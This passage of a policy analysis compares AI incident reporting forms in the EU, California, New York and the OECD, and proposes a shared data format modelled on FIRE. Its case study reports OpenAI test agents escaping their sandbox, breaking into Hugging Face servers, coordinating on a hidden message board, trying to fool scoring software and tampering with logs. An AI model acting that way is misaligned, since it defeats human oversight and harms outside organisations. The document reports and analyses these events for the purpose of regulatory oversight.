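The word "model" appears on all the forms, but its meaning varies. On the high-risk form it apparently means the product's designation, as in a model of washing machine. On the general-purpose form it means the AI model involved in the incident. The OECD asks whether and how the incident was linked to the AI model, which is a question about causes. The California and New York forms use the word only in the question about internal use, and the developer doesn't have to name the model.

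Anyone who built a crosswalk by matching field labels, as software that merges databases often does, would therefore pair "HireFast 300" with the name of a language model and treat both as answers to the same question. The error would be hard to spot later because both entries look like plausible product names.

No form has separate fields for the product and the AI model inside it (rows 9 and 10). The high-risk form and the OECD's list ask for the product, the general-purpose form asks for the AI model, and each leaves the other item to the narrative. This gap is more serious because an official would struggle to trace failures in several products to one model.

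Sidhu and colleagues' proposed template doesn't fully solve this. It has repeatable fields for the name and version of the model behind each system that contributed to the incident, but no field for the product's name. A job applicant or employer is likely to know only the product, and would have to leave a mandatory field blank or enter the product's name in it.

Engineers may also need more than a model's name and version to fix it. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the access channel and the location too. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people can reach it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. A safeguard may fail in only one of these. Most of the 12 forms in the survey asked only for the model's name or left further details to an open question. The Code's definition of a model covers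 different versions and safeguards, but the nine items don't include the access channel.

### Boxes and narrative

The high-risk form has boxes for the type of harm and the OECD has lists for most of its criteria, while the general-purpose form and the two state forms rely on descriptions. In California and New York, 12 of the 30 elements can go only in the narrative, and the law calls for a "short and plain statement". A developer could write: "Our model ignored an order to stop a warehouse robot, and the robot broke a worker's arm." This is short, plain and quite informative, but it omits the country, the product and the name of the AI model.

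Boxes would have prompted the developer to give all three facts. But one weakness of boxes is that two forms can ask the same question and offer different answers. Row 16 marks both the Commission's high-risk form and the OECD's form "same" because both ask for the type of harm. The Commission's form has a single box for harm to a person's health, while the OECD's separates physical from psychological harm and also has an option for damage to reputation, which the Commission's lacks. The marks in the crosswalk compare only the questions, so matching marks don't guarantee that the answers can be added up.

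Lists also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues note that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a classification of AI methods that predates transformers, the design behind today's language models. An authority that keeps revising its list can no longer compare one year with the next. Boxes are therefore better suited to things that change slowly, such as countries and kinds of injury, and should be used more carefully for technical causes.

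The best way to ask about causes is probably to combine tick boxes with a written description. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions without guidance may produce uninformative reports unless a formal investigation follows. The Commission asks for "likely causality", and a provider could answer only "software error". In the template from Sidhu and colleagues, the reporter describes the suspected factors and then ticks categories such as data, user behaviour or organisational context. The categories remind the reporter what to consider, and the description lets readers check whether the ticks make sense. The OECD's question about how the system was related to the incident works similarly.

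None of the forms has a separate field for failed safeguards. The general-purpose form comes closest, because its root cause analysis includes failures and circumventions of safeguards. This information is some of the most useful on any of the forms, since another developer may depend on the same kind of safeguard, but it isn't due until the final report.

### Describing evidence and handing it over

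The OECD form requires supporting material and lets the submitter upload files, while the Code of Practice asks for a description of the available material, after which the AI Office can request the material itself. A description is often enough at first for an authority with legal powers, because conversation logs can contain private information about thousands of people.

Uploading evidence can also put the reporter in legal danger. Longpre and colleagues point out that when an AI system has generated images of child sexual abuse, even possessing or submitting the evidence may be a crime. Of the 12 forms they surveyed, including the OECD's, only the AI Incident Database's had guidance for such cases. A victim's parent who tried to meet the OECD's requirement for supporting material could break the law. Any country that adopts the criteria should let the submitter describe this kind of evidence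 without attaching it.

### Internal use

Only the state laws include a field for whether an incident was associated with internal use of a model. A provider filling in the EU's general-purpose form would probably reveal this when describing the chain of events, but it could describe an accident on its own servers without making clear who was using the model or why. The OECD asks how widely a system is deployed, but its option for narrow deployment, as in a company or a city, could cover either a developer using its own model or a company that bought a product.

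The question complements another reporting duty in both states. Large frontier developers must send California a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page explains. New York's law, as published by the New York State Senate, contains the same duty, except that the state has to agree to any other schedule. An official who receives an incident report with "yes" in this field can check the latest summary to see whether the developer had foreseen the problem. If the summary rated the risk as low three weeks before the incident, the official can ask the developer why.

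But the developer doesn't have to name the model in the incident report. If the developer runs four models internally, the official may not know which part of the summary to read. The field would be much more useful with the model's name beside it.

A yes-or-no answer also hides large differences. The answer would be "yes" both for a model that escapes during a supervised test and for one that sabotages the company's daily programming work. The words "associated with" are also unclear. If an engineer uses a model internally to write code for a customer's product, and the code later injures somebody, the incident is arguably associated with internal use even though the harm occurred outside the company. A list with options for testing, research and everyday work would take the developer no more effort to fill in.

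Such a field would also help the AI Office decide whether a report was mandatory and whether other developers should expect to report similar events, because EU law's coverage of a model used only inside a company depends on what the company uses it for.

### Published comparisons

No published field-by-field comparison appears to cover all five instruments. The closest, by Sidhu and colleagues, compares how the Commission's form, the OECD's criteria and the proposal from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology treat dates, systems, causes and impact. Its main findings, which agree with the table above, are that the Commission identifies a system as a product and counts only users, while the OECD asks more about how people were using the system and who was affected. The paper also compares California's and New York's definitions of an incident, but not the contents of their reports.

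Sidhu and colleagues cite the template for general-purpose models as their source for fields such as the serial number and firmware version, but these fields are on the high-risk form. What they describe as the Commission's approach is therefore its approach to high-risk systems. It would be a mistake to apply their description to both EU forms, which share only six of the 30 elements.

The table also differs from their comparison on two points. They find three incident dates on the Commission's form (start, end and detection), while the table adds a fourth, the date on which the company knew the incident was reportable. They also conclude that every framework tries to quantify the severity of harm. That seems too favourable, because the high-risk form has no severity field and the OECD's criterion has no clear place for a figure.

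The survey by Longpre and colleagues compares fields in more detail, but of the five forms, it includes only the OECD's. Its purpose is also different. Their own system, FLARE-AI, helps researchers and users send one report to several developers and databases, and they say it doesn't prepare submissions for regulators. Organisations that receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether the reporter has already made the problem public or is about to. This affects how urgently they must act, since other people can copy an attack as soon as they read about it. Only two of the 12 forms surveyed asked for this, and none of the five instruments does, although a company reporting a stolen model to the AI Office would presumably mention it if the theft was already public.

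*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, and found only six compatible fields. One recorded the sectors and countries affected, for example, while the other was better at recording who was harmed. Neither database had to follow a statute, and both collect much the same kind of event from public sources. People who design forms separately tend to produce incompatible ones, even when they want roughly the same information, so different laws don't fully explain the differences between the legal forms.

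Other studies compare the reporting duties rather than the form fields. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, compares what California, New York and the EU require of developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts the reporting timelines. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) breaks each reporting duty into a recipient, a trigger, a time limit and a consequence for not reporting. Of its 105 records on the subject, 78 are for texts confirmed to contain no such duty. It excludes American and Chinese rules on general-purpose AI, including California's law, so it doesn't compare the American reports with the European ones.

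Readers should check which legal text a comparison uses. Gluck (2025), in *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, compares California's law with the New York bill of June 2025. Lawmakers have since replaced that bill's definition of an incident. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) quotes California's whistleblower provision as if it defined what developers must report. That provision covers thefts of model weights that damage property, so a company that relied on the quotation would think it had to report thefts that California doesn't require it to.

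## Two incidents entered on every form

The first incident happened in July 2026, when AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts other companies' AI models. OpenAI and outside investigators have published enough about it for an outsider to fill in most fields on the forms. In the second incident, which is invented, a hiring tool rejects 12,000 applicants because of their ethnicity.

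### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some safeguards off so that the results would show their full ability. The models were not supposed to have open internet access, but they got around this restriction on 8 July. From 11 to 13 July, they compromised part of Hugging Face's systems while looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, also took part.

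According to OpenAI's technical report, the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts at four other online services. OpenAI's own customers lost no data, and there are no reports of injuries.

Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the models' behaviour, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 AI agents meant to work separately had set up a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face directly.

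Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. A security alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July. The company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and went public on 21 July. But it had seen warning signs since late May, when an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June another alert led staff to the message board, and they advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software service, yet testing resumed two days later. OpenAI now acknowledges that it should have responded earlier to some of these signs.

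### What OpenAI told the AI Office

Euractiv confirms that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, as do Bastians and Herbosch. According to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI had informed the Commission before going public. That would put the first contact on 20 or 21 July, but it could have been a phone call or an email rather than the formal report, whose date is not public.

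The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, requires a report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. If the five days started on 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection, the report was due by 25 July. A stricter official might argue that the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own software service was already a serious breach. In that case, a first report was due by 10 July, before the attack on Hugging Face began.

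The public record is worse for an earlier incident, in which OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* adds that the spokesperson would not say when the report had arrived. If the AI Office published a list of the reports it receives, with dates, outsiders could tell which account is right.

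### Whether EU law required the report

Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, published by the think tank CEP, argues that it probably falls outside the reporting rules because the model was unreleased and the test internal. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

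This argument works for the research model but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology companies, notes that GPT-5.6 Sol is a released product available in Europe. An exemption for testing before release can hardly cover tests of a model customers already use. GPT-5.6 Sol had the smaller role, but OpenAI says the model's agents reproduced one of the attacks and copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

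The Commission appears to go further and argue that the Act can cover even an unreleased model. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) set out the dispute, which Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises. An unnamed Commission official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, replied that the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that somebody had put into service.

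Scannell is probably right that a model does not enter the market by escaping. The Commission's better argument is that the exemption covers testing, and breaking into another company was never part of the test. That would remove the exemption, but the Commission would still have to show that the reporting duty applies to a model that OpenAI never offered to anyone.

The duty to report also applies only if the incident was serious. None of the harms listed in the Act clearly fits, because nobody was hurt and Hugging Face recovered, although the copied code might count as harm to property. The duty therefore depends mainly on the AI Office's view that serious cybersecurity breaches also count, and OpenAI could hardly dispute that view after signing the Code.

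OpenAI probably had to report the intrusion, because a released model took part and the company had signed the Code. Neither fact depends on how much damage the agents did. If the research model had acted alone, the same intrusion might not have been reportable.

### The AI Office's questions

The Commission could not yet impose fines when the intrusion happened, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August. It started asking questions soon afterwards. OpenAI had voluntarily given it documents, and so had Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information.

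Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. Constantin (2026) adds in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot escape. Virkkunen also met the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise on the Act. They raised concerns that many incidents may go unreported.

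According to Uuk, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information in November, including the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Two extra fields on the general-purpose form, one for a review of the risk assessment and one for the number of incidents, would have covered part of this request in advance.

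### Why California did not require a report

In August, a Cal OES official said the incident fell below the reporting threshold. Most of the definition was easy to rule out, because nobody had been hurt and the damage was far too small to count as a catastrophe.

The remaining type is deception of the developer. METR and Redwood's findings, published two weeks after the official spoke, make it harder to rule out. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents tried to trick the test's scoring software into accepting cheats and tried to tamper with logs. The law's exception for tests should not apply, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills, not deception.

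OpenAI could reply that fooling a scoring program is cheating on an exam, not subverting the company's monitoring. It could also deny that the behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, though this would be awkward after it publicly called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control. A report under this heading would have been defensible, but so is the state's answer. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) still gave that answer as the state's position in September.

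Three proposals or orders followed.

OpenAI asked California on 21 August to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes it as the first major AI company to do so. OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. It also wants developers to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, which it would define as conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. Its other request is for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

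This definition fits the Hugging Face intrusion so closely that it may be too narrow. It would not cover what happened in the following days, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, because no third party was involved. It would also not cover an escaped model that destroyed another company's data without revealing any of it. Lawmakers would also have to make sure that the new definition applied to reporting incidents, not only to monitoring for them.

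Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom made a mistake in settling for it. In 2024, Newsom vetoed Wiener's earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047. That bill's list of reportable incidents resembled the one in New York's June 2025 bill, and would probably have covered the Hugging Face intrusion.

Newsom responded in September with an executive order that revives parts of the vetoed bill, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations he requested on loss-of-control incidents could cover more incidents than OpenAI's proposal, because an agent can escape control without touching anyone else's systems. But until lawmakers change the definitions, a repeat of the July incident would not clearly be reportable in California.

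### The Hugging Face facts on each form

The next table enters the public facts on all five forms, whether or not the law required a report.

| Public fact | EU, general-purpose (in force) | EU, high-risk (draft) | California (in force) and New York (from 1 January 2027) | OECD (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reached the internet on 8 July, and the last known intrusion ended on 19 July | Start and end dates | Start and end dates | One date | Date of first known occurrence |
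| OpenAI received the alert on 19 July and made the connection on 20 July | No field | Date of detection; date known to be reportable | No field | No field |
| Agents ran code on 41 servers and copied private code | Resulting harm | Free text; box for property or for "all other reportable incidents" | Short statement | Type of harm |
| The victims were Hugging Face and account holders at other services | Victim or affected group | Free text | Short statement | Affected stakeholders |
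| GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model were involved | Model involved | Free text | Short statement, if OpenAI chose to name them | Name and version |
| OpenAI was testing the models internally | Chain of events | Free text | Internal use: yes | Description |
| About 700 agents took part in the attack | Chain of events | Free text | Short statement | Link to the interaction of several AI systems |
| OpenAI's monitoring of the models' reasoning did not cover the test | Root cause analysis | Root causes | No field | Description |
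| Staff saw warning signs in May and June | Near misses, but only from monitoring of a released model | No field | No field | No field |
| OpenAI locked away the research model and improved isolation and monitoring | Response | Remedial actions | No field | Actions taken |
| Hugging Face informed the police | No field | Authorities informed, if OpenAI included reports by others | No field | No field |

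The last fact comes from The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

**The start date** depends on which event OpenAI counts as the beginning. It could enter 8 July, when the agents reached the internet; 11 July, when they first got into Hugging Face's systems; or a date in May, when agents first left each other messages. The incident looks like a failure that OpenAI caught in 11 days if the form says 8 July, but like a problem the company missed for two months if it says May. METR and Redwood concentrated on 7 to 13 July, a period OpenAI had defined, so a company's choice of dates can also shape what outsiders investigate. An official should therefore ask what happened before the date on the form.

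**Warning signs** fit almost no field on the forms. They are probably the most useful facts in the case, because they show that OpenAI had the information to stop the test before the attack. They don't fit the near-miss field because the research model was never on the market, so OpenAI would have to include them in its root cause analysis.

The empty fields also show how well the forms fit. On the high-risk form, the EU database registration number and the serial and batch numbers would stay blank. There is no public sign that OpenAI used the general-purpose form's field for recommendations to the authority. It could have recommended that the AI Office alert other developers, since it has warned that their models will soon be capable of the same thing. The OECD's field for steps to reproduce the incident should also stay empty for safety.

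The most important field on California's form, which asks why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, is blank. If OpenAI accepted the state's view, it had nothing to write there, and the other three answers would have had no legal purpose. Even a company that wanted to report might hesitate to argue that it had met the definition. A non-profit has since sued OpenAI, claiming that the intrusion broke California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the case completely without merit, but a report stating that its models had deceived it would not help its defence.

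The OECD's monitor has already classified the event twice, based on news coverage. Its first entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), dated 21 July, lists economic and reputational harm and gives the severity as an ordinary AI incident. A week later, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) added harm to human or fundamental rights without specifying which right was affected. It also describes four other platforms as breached, while OpenAI describes the use of one account at each of four services.

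### An invented case: 12,000 rejected applicants

The following company, its customers and all the dates are invented. In January 2028, a small Irish company starts selling a recruitment tool built on a large developer's language model, which is on the EU's list of models with systemic risk. After an update in February, the tool rejects 5,000 applicants at an employer in Belgium, 4,000 in Italy and 3,000 in Poland because of their ethnicity. On Monday 6 March, the Belgian employer notices the pattern and tells the company. On Thursday 9 March, the company finds the same pattern in its other customers' results.

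EU law forbids ethnic discrimination in hiring, and 12,000 people in three countries is very likely enough to meet the "large scale" condition in the Commission's draft guidance. The company must therefore report.

The company's deadline depends on how much it knows. On 6 March it knows of harm in one country, so it has 15 days, until 21 March. On 9 March it learns that the same practice has harmed people in three countries at once, which is probably a widespread infringement with a two-day limit. The second day is a Saturday, so the EU's rules on time limits would move the deadline to Monday 13 March. The Act requires the company to investigate without delay, even though it could seem to gain more than a week by not checking its other customers.

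National authorities enforce the rules for AI systems (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), so the company would send three reports. The developer of the language model might have to send the AI Office a fourth within 15 days of learning that its model was involved.

| Invented fact | EU, high-risk (draft) | EU, general-purpose (in force) | OECD (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool rejected applicants because of their ethnicity | Box for fundamental rights | Resulting harm | Impact on rights; severity: serious incident |
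| It rejected 12,000 people | Free text; "users affected" could be 3 | Victim or affected group; number optional | Option for affected stakeholders, but no box for the number |
| They applied in Belgium, Italy and Poland | One authority on each report | Description of the harm | Countries |
| The employers used it for hiring | Intended purpose | Chain of events | Business function: human resources |
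| The small company made the tool | Provider; name of the system | Chain of events, if the developer knows | Organisations; name and version |
| The tool ran on a particular language model | Free text | Model involved | Free text |
| An update in February caused the problem | Root causes | Root cause analysis | Link to the AI model, if the update changed the model |

The OECD's list suits this case best. One report could record all three countries, the use in hiring and the violation of rights in searchable fields. On the EU's high-risk form, the Belgian authority would learn of Italy and Poland only if the company mentioned them in the text.

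The case is not reportable in California or New York. The Irish company is not a frontier developer. The language model's developer may well be one, but a rights infringement is not a critical safety incident. The case would still not be reportable if the three employers were in Los Angeles, New York and Buffalo.

### Where the gaps are

None of the American state laws clearly requires a report on either incident, but the reasons differ. California, New York and Illinois could cover an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face by dropping the injury condition for loss of control, and the proposals since August point in that direction. None of those proposals would cover the hiring case, and perhaps none should, because these laws are about disasters from the most powerful models. A state that wants reports on biased hiring tools would do better to create a separate reporting duty for the companies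 that make and use them.

The EU's rules can require reports of both incidents, but only under conditions that have little to do with the harm. The Hugging Face incident is reportable largely because a released model took part. Whether the hiring incident is reportable depends on when the tool first went on sale. If it had gone on sale two months earlier and its design had not changed significantly since, the Irish company would not have to report the same 12,000 rejections.

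The two incidents would also reach the EU on different forms and mostly through different offices. Only the OECD's criteria put both incidents on one form, and no company has to fill it in.

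## How the forms could be made to exchange data

A company could enter each fact once and let software produce the separate reports. This is a more modest goal than a single worldwide form, which would need an agreement between the EU, California and New York, and there is no sign of one. Somebody would have to write rules that convert an answer on one form into an answer on another, and such rules work much better in one direction than in the other.

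### From New York's report to the EU form

In an earlier example, an AI agent in a hospital kept changing the settings of infusion pumps after staff had ordered it to stop, and a patient died. The developer found the logs on 1 March 2027. Suppose the hospital is in Lyon, so the developer has to report to both New York's DIGIT and the EU's AI Office. Its New York report could be as short as this:

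| New York item | Answer |
|---|---|
| Date | 24 February 2027 |
| Reasons it qualifies | The developer lost control of a frontier model, and this caused a death |
| Short and plain statement | An agent running on our model ignored an order to stop and kept changing the settings of infusion pumps. A patient died. |
| Internal use | No |

The next table moves these answers to the EU form for general-purpose models.

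| EU item | What the New York report supplies |
|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates | One date, which could be the start, the end or the day of the death |
| 2. Harm and victim | A patient died |
| 3. Chain of events | The order, the agent's behaviour and the death, but not how the agent got access to the pumps |
| 4. Model involved | Nothing, because "our model" has no name or version |
| 5. Available material | Nothing |
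| 6. Response | Nothing |
| 7. Recommendations to the authority | Nothing |
| 8. Root cause analysis | Nothing, but the first report doesn't need it |
| 9. Related patterns, such as near misses | Nothing, but the first report doesn't need it |

After conversion, only one of the seven items due in the initial EU report is complete. The Code of Practice lets a provider state that it does not have some information yet, but software should not fill the gaps with that statement. The developer knows its model's name and left it out only because New York's report has no field for it. A blank can mean that the company doesn't know the answer, that the question doesn't apply, or that the form had no such question. A converter has to record the reason for each blank, or EU officials will think the developer doesn't know its model's name.

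The EU report is the better basis for the New York report, even though the New York report is due first. Its deadline is 4 March if the developer counts from the discovery of the logs, and the EU report is due on 11 March.

### From the EU form to New York's report

Now suppose the developer writes the initial EU report first.

| EU item | Developer's answer | In the New York report |
|---|---|---|
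| Dates | 22 to 24 February 2027 | One date |
| Harm and victim | One patient died | Kept in the statement |
| Chain of events | The hospital connected the agent to its pumps on 22 February, and the agent began changing their settings. On 24 February it ignored an order to stop, and a patient died | Shortened in the statement |
| Model | Model 5, version 5.2 | Lost |
| Material | Logs of the agent's actions and of the staff's orders | Lost |
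| Response | Disconnected all customers' agents from medical equipment | Lost |
| Recommendations | Warn other hospitals that use similar agents | Lost |

The New York report is now almost complete. The question about internal use can be answered from the chain of events, because a hospital was using the agent. The report still lacks the reason the incident qualifies, since the EU form has no field for it. Someone has to decide whether the incident was a loss of control as New York defines it. A language model could draft the answer, but the developer is responsible for it.

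If the developer then converted the short New York report back to the EU form, it would get the nearly empty table from the first conversion. The model's version, the logs and the response would be missing. No software could restore them, because many different EU reports convert to the same New York report. For example, an incident with version 4.1, no surviving logs and no response could have produced the same report.

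A detailed report can therefore be converted to a less detailed one mostly by leaving things out, while the reverse requires new facts. But no form is the most detailed in every field. New York's has two questions that the EU form lacks, so neither can serve as the master copy. The developer should keep one full record that answers the questions on every form it may have to file, and produce each report from that record.

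### A shared core with extensions

Banks already have a design for such a record. The *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025) comes from the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. FIRE defines 87 items of information about operational incidents, including cyberattacks. An authority that fully adopts the format uses 48 of these items, and the other 39 are optional.

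An AI record could work in much the same way, with a core of facts that every authority needs.

| Core field | What the company enters |
|---|---|
| Incident number | Its own number for the incident, the same on every report |
| Report stage | Initial, intermediate or final |
| Reporter | Name, role and contact details |
| Dates | Six separate dates |
| Countries | Every country where the incident occurred |
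| Product | Name and version |
| Underlying AI model | Developer, name and version |
| Type of harm | One or more answers from a fixed list |
| People harmed | A number, marked as known, estimated or unknown |
| Description | What happened, in free text |
| Action taken | Free text |
| Legal tests | Each law's definition and whether the incident meets it |
| Recipients | Every authority that has received a report |

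The incident number is the simplest of these fields and one of the most useful. In FIRE, authorities use the company's own number to recognise reports about the same incident, and a second field lets the company link related incidents. The Irish company in the invented hiring case would put the same number on its reports to Belgium, Italy and Poland, so each authority could see that the others held reports on the same fault.

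**Extensions** hold questions found in only one regime. Internal use would belong to an extension for the American states, near misses to one for the AI Office, and the EU database registration number to one for high-risk systems. An authority could ignore another regime's extension without losing anything from the core. The FSB does not let an authority that follows FIRE fully add items of its own, because every local addition means more work for companies. That rule would be too strict for AI, since existing laws already require items that have no counterpart elsewhere.

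Fixed lists need conversion rules for both directions. The OECD's options for physical and psychological harm both convert to the European Commission's box for harm to health, provided the harm is serious. In the other direction, the box converts to "physical or psychological, not specified", and the software must not choose between the two. The Commission's form has no box for damage to reputation, so a rule has to send it to the free text.

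The FSB faced a similar problem with severity, because every bank has its own scale. FIRE has one field for the bank's own rating, such as "Severity 2", and another for a common scale from "nil" to "extreme". An AI incident record could likewise keep the original answer beside the converted one, so that anyone could check the conversion.

FIRE also has separate lists for what happened, what caused it and what harm it did. The FSB found that authorities' lists of incident types often mixed these up. "Phishing", for example, is a method of attack, and the resulting event may be a data breach. Separate lists let a company report the event on the first day and add the cause after identifying it.

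**Separate dates** would record when the incident started and ended, when it was detected, when the company first had good reason to believe that its own system or model was involved, when the incident was resolved, and when the report was made. FIRE has close equivalents for most of these, but not for when the company first had good reason to believe it was involved, which is the date that matters most for AI deadlines. FIRE's times include the time zone, which is needed to apply New York's 72-hour limit to a developer in San Francisco. Its rules also reject impossible combinations, such as a detection time before the incident occurred.

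**A record of the legal test** would show why the company reported to one authority and not to another. In FIRE, a bank states what kind of trigger led it to report to each recipient and can add an explanation, such as an estimated loss of more than $1 million. In an AI incident report, each entry could name the law, the part of the definition tested, whether the incident met it and the date of the decision. OpenAI's record of the Hugging Face intrusion might then have contained "EU, serious cybersecurity breach: met" and "California, loss of control causing death or injury: not met". Each authority needs only its own entry, so the company wouldn't have to send California's entry to Brussels, which its lawyers may not want to do.

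**Version numbers** show which conversion rules apply to a report. Suppose the final version of the Commission's high-risk template replaces "users affected" with "people affected". A converter that ignored the version would then add three employers counted in one report to 12,000 applicants counted in another. Each report should therefore state the version of its form, as a FIRE report does, and each conversion rule should state which versions it connects.

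### Experience in finance and cybersecurity

The FSB's working group estimated that more than 80% of FIRE's items would need little or moderate effort to design. The rest took several rounds of workshops with authorities and companies. An AI format would probably divide the same way. Fields for countries and dates would be easy to design, while those for severity and causes would be hard.

Getting authorities to use the format is harder. FIRE is voluntary and sets no common reporting triggers or deadlines. The FSB argues that banks could use it to translate between existing forms even if no authority adopted it. The GFMA, a trade association for large financial firms, expected this benefit to be limited in practice (GFMA, 2024). It also warned that partial adoption would create work, because firms would keep their existing processes in some countries and build new ones for FIRE in others.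 It was encouraged that the Bank of England had designed a proposed template to be as compatible as possible with FIRE.

GFMA's warning applies less to frontier developers. A bank may report many computer failures a year, but a frontier developer will probably file only a few incident reports, so a common format would save the developer little typing. The authorities would benefit most, because they could match and count incidents. Developers therefore have little reason to create the format themselves, and an authority will probably have to lead the work.

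The FSB has done much of the technical work, and others can copy it. FSB's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE) taxonomy package* (2025) describes the data dictionary published with FIRE and the files that let software read and check the reports. A summary from the Bank for International Settlements, *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2026), also describes a spreadsheet for training staff. The FSB plans a workshop in 2027 to review how the format has worked.

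DORA, the EU's law on computer failures in finance, requires banks across the EU to report major incidents on the same template. The EU could also make a common format compulsory for its two AI forms, but it could not impose that format on California.

**The Cyber Resilience Act** instead has a common platform, in use since 11 September 2026. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) describes the process. A manufacturer files one notification with a national response team, usually in the country of its main EU establishment. That team forwards it to the teams in other countries where the product is available, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, normally gets a copy at once. Under the same arrangement, the Irish recruitment company would file one report instead of three.

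The platform's first version has a good format but no interface through which a company's software can submit a report, so an employee has to type each notification into a web page. A manufacturer that chooses the wrong national team may have to file again. The AI Office's template is a PDF or Word document, which creates a similar problem. An authority that wants to exchange data should accept structured files from the start.

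Forwarding a report can also be dangerous, because it might describe a software flaw that nobody has fixed yet or a prompt that disables a model's safeguards. According to the European Commission, the first team to receive a cybersecurity notification may delay sharing it in exceptional circumstances. An AI incident reporting platform would need a similar rule.

### The EU's planned entry point

The EU is negotiating a single entry point for reports required under several laws, but the current plan would not cover AI Act reports. The Commission proposed it in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a separate package from the Omnibus on AI that postponed the high-risk rules. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus Q&A session* (2025) names five laws that can require reports of the same event: NIS2, CER, DORA, GDPR (data protection) and eIDAS (electronic identity). Telefónica's *Regulatory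 Simplification* notes that AI incident reporting is not yet included. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text from May 2026, also does not list the AI Act among the laws it would amend.

Member states have since rejected a single portal. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the Council's position of October 2026 would instead create an entry point in each country. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) adds that the position would also create an EU-level information point and further harmonise the rules on notification, including across borders. The European Parliament has not yet agreed its position, so either the portal or the list of laws could still change. Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* mentions plans to add electricity and aviation rules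 later, which suggests that the Commission's design could also accept AI reports.

Including the AI Act in the portal would not by itself make the forms compatible. The Commission's proposal would leave the NIS2 triggers, contents and deadlines unchanged, and the portal would forward the reports, as Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains. In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE calls for including AI Act reports, using one template for all the laws and setting a common 72-hour deadline that starts only when the company has confirmed an incident.

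A single template is a good idea, but starting the reporting deadline at confirmation, as proposed, would weaken AI incident reporting. Under the Code of Practice, a reasonable suspicion is enough to start the deadline. If it started at confirmation, a company could delay its report by investigating slowly.

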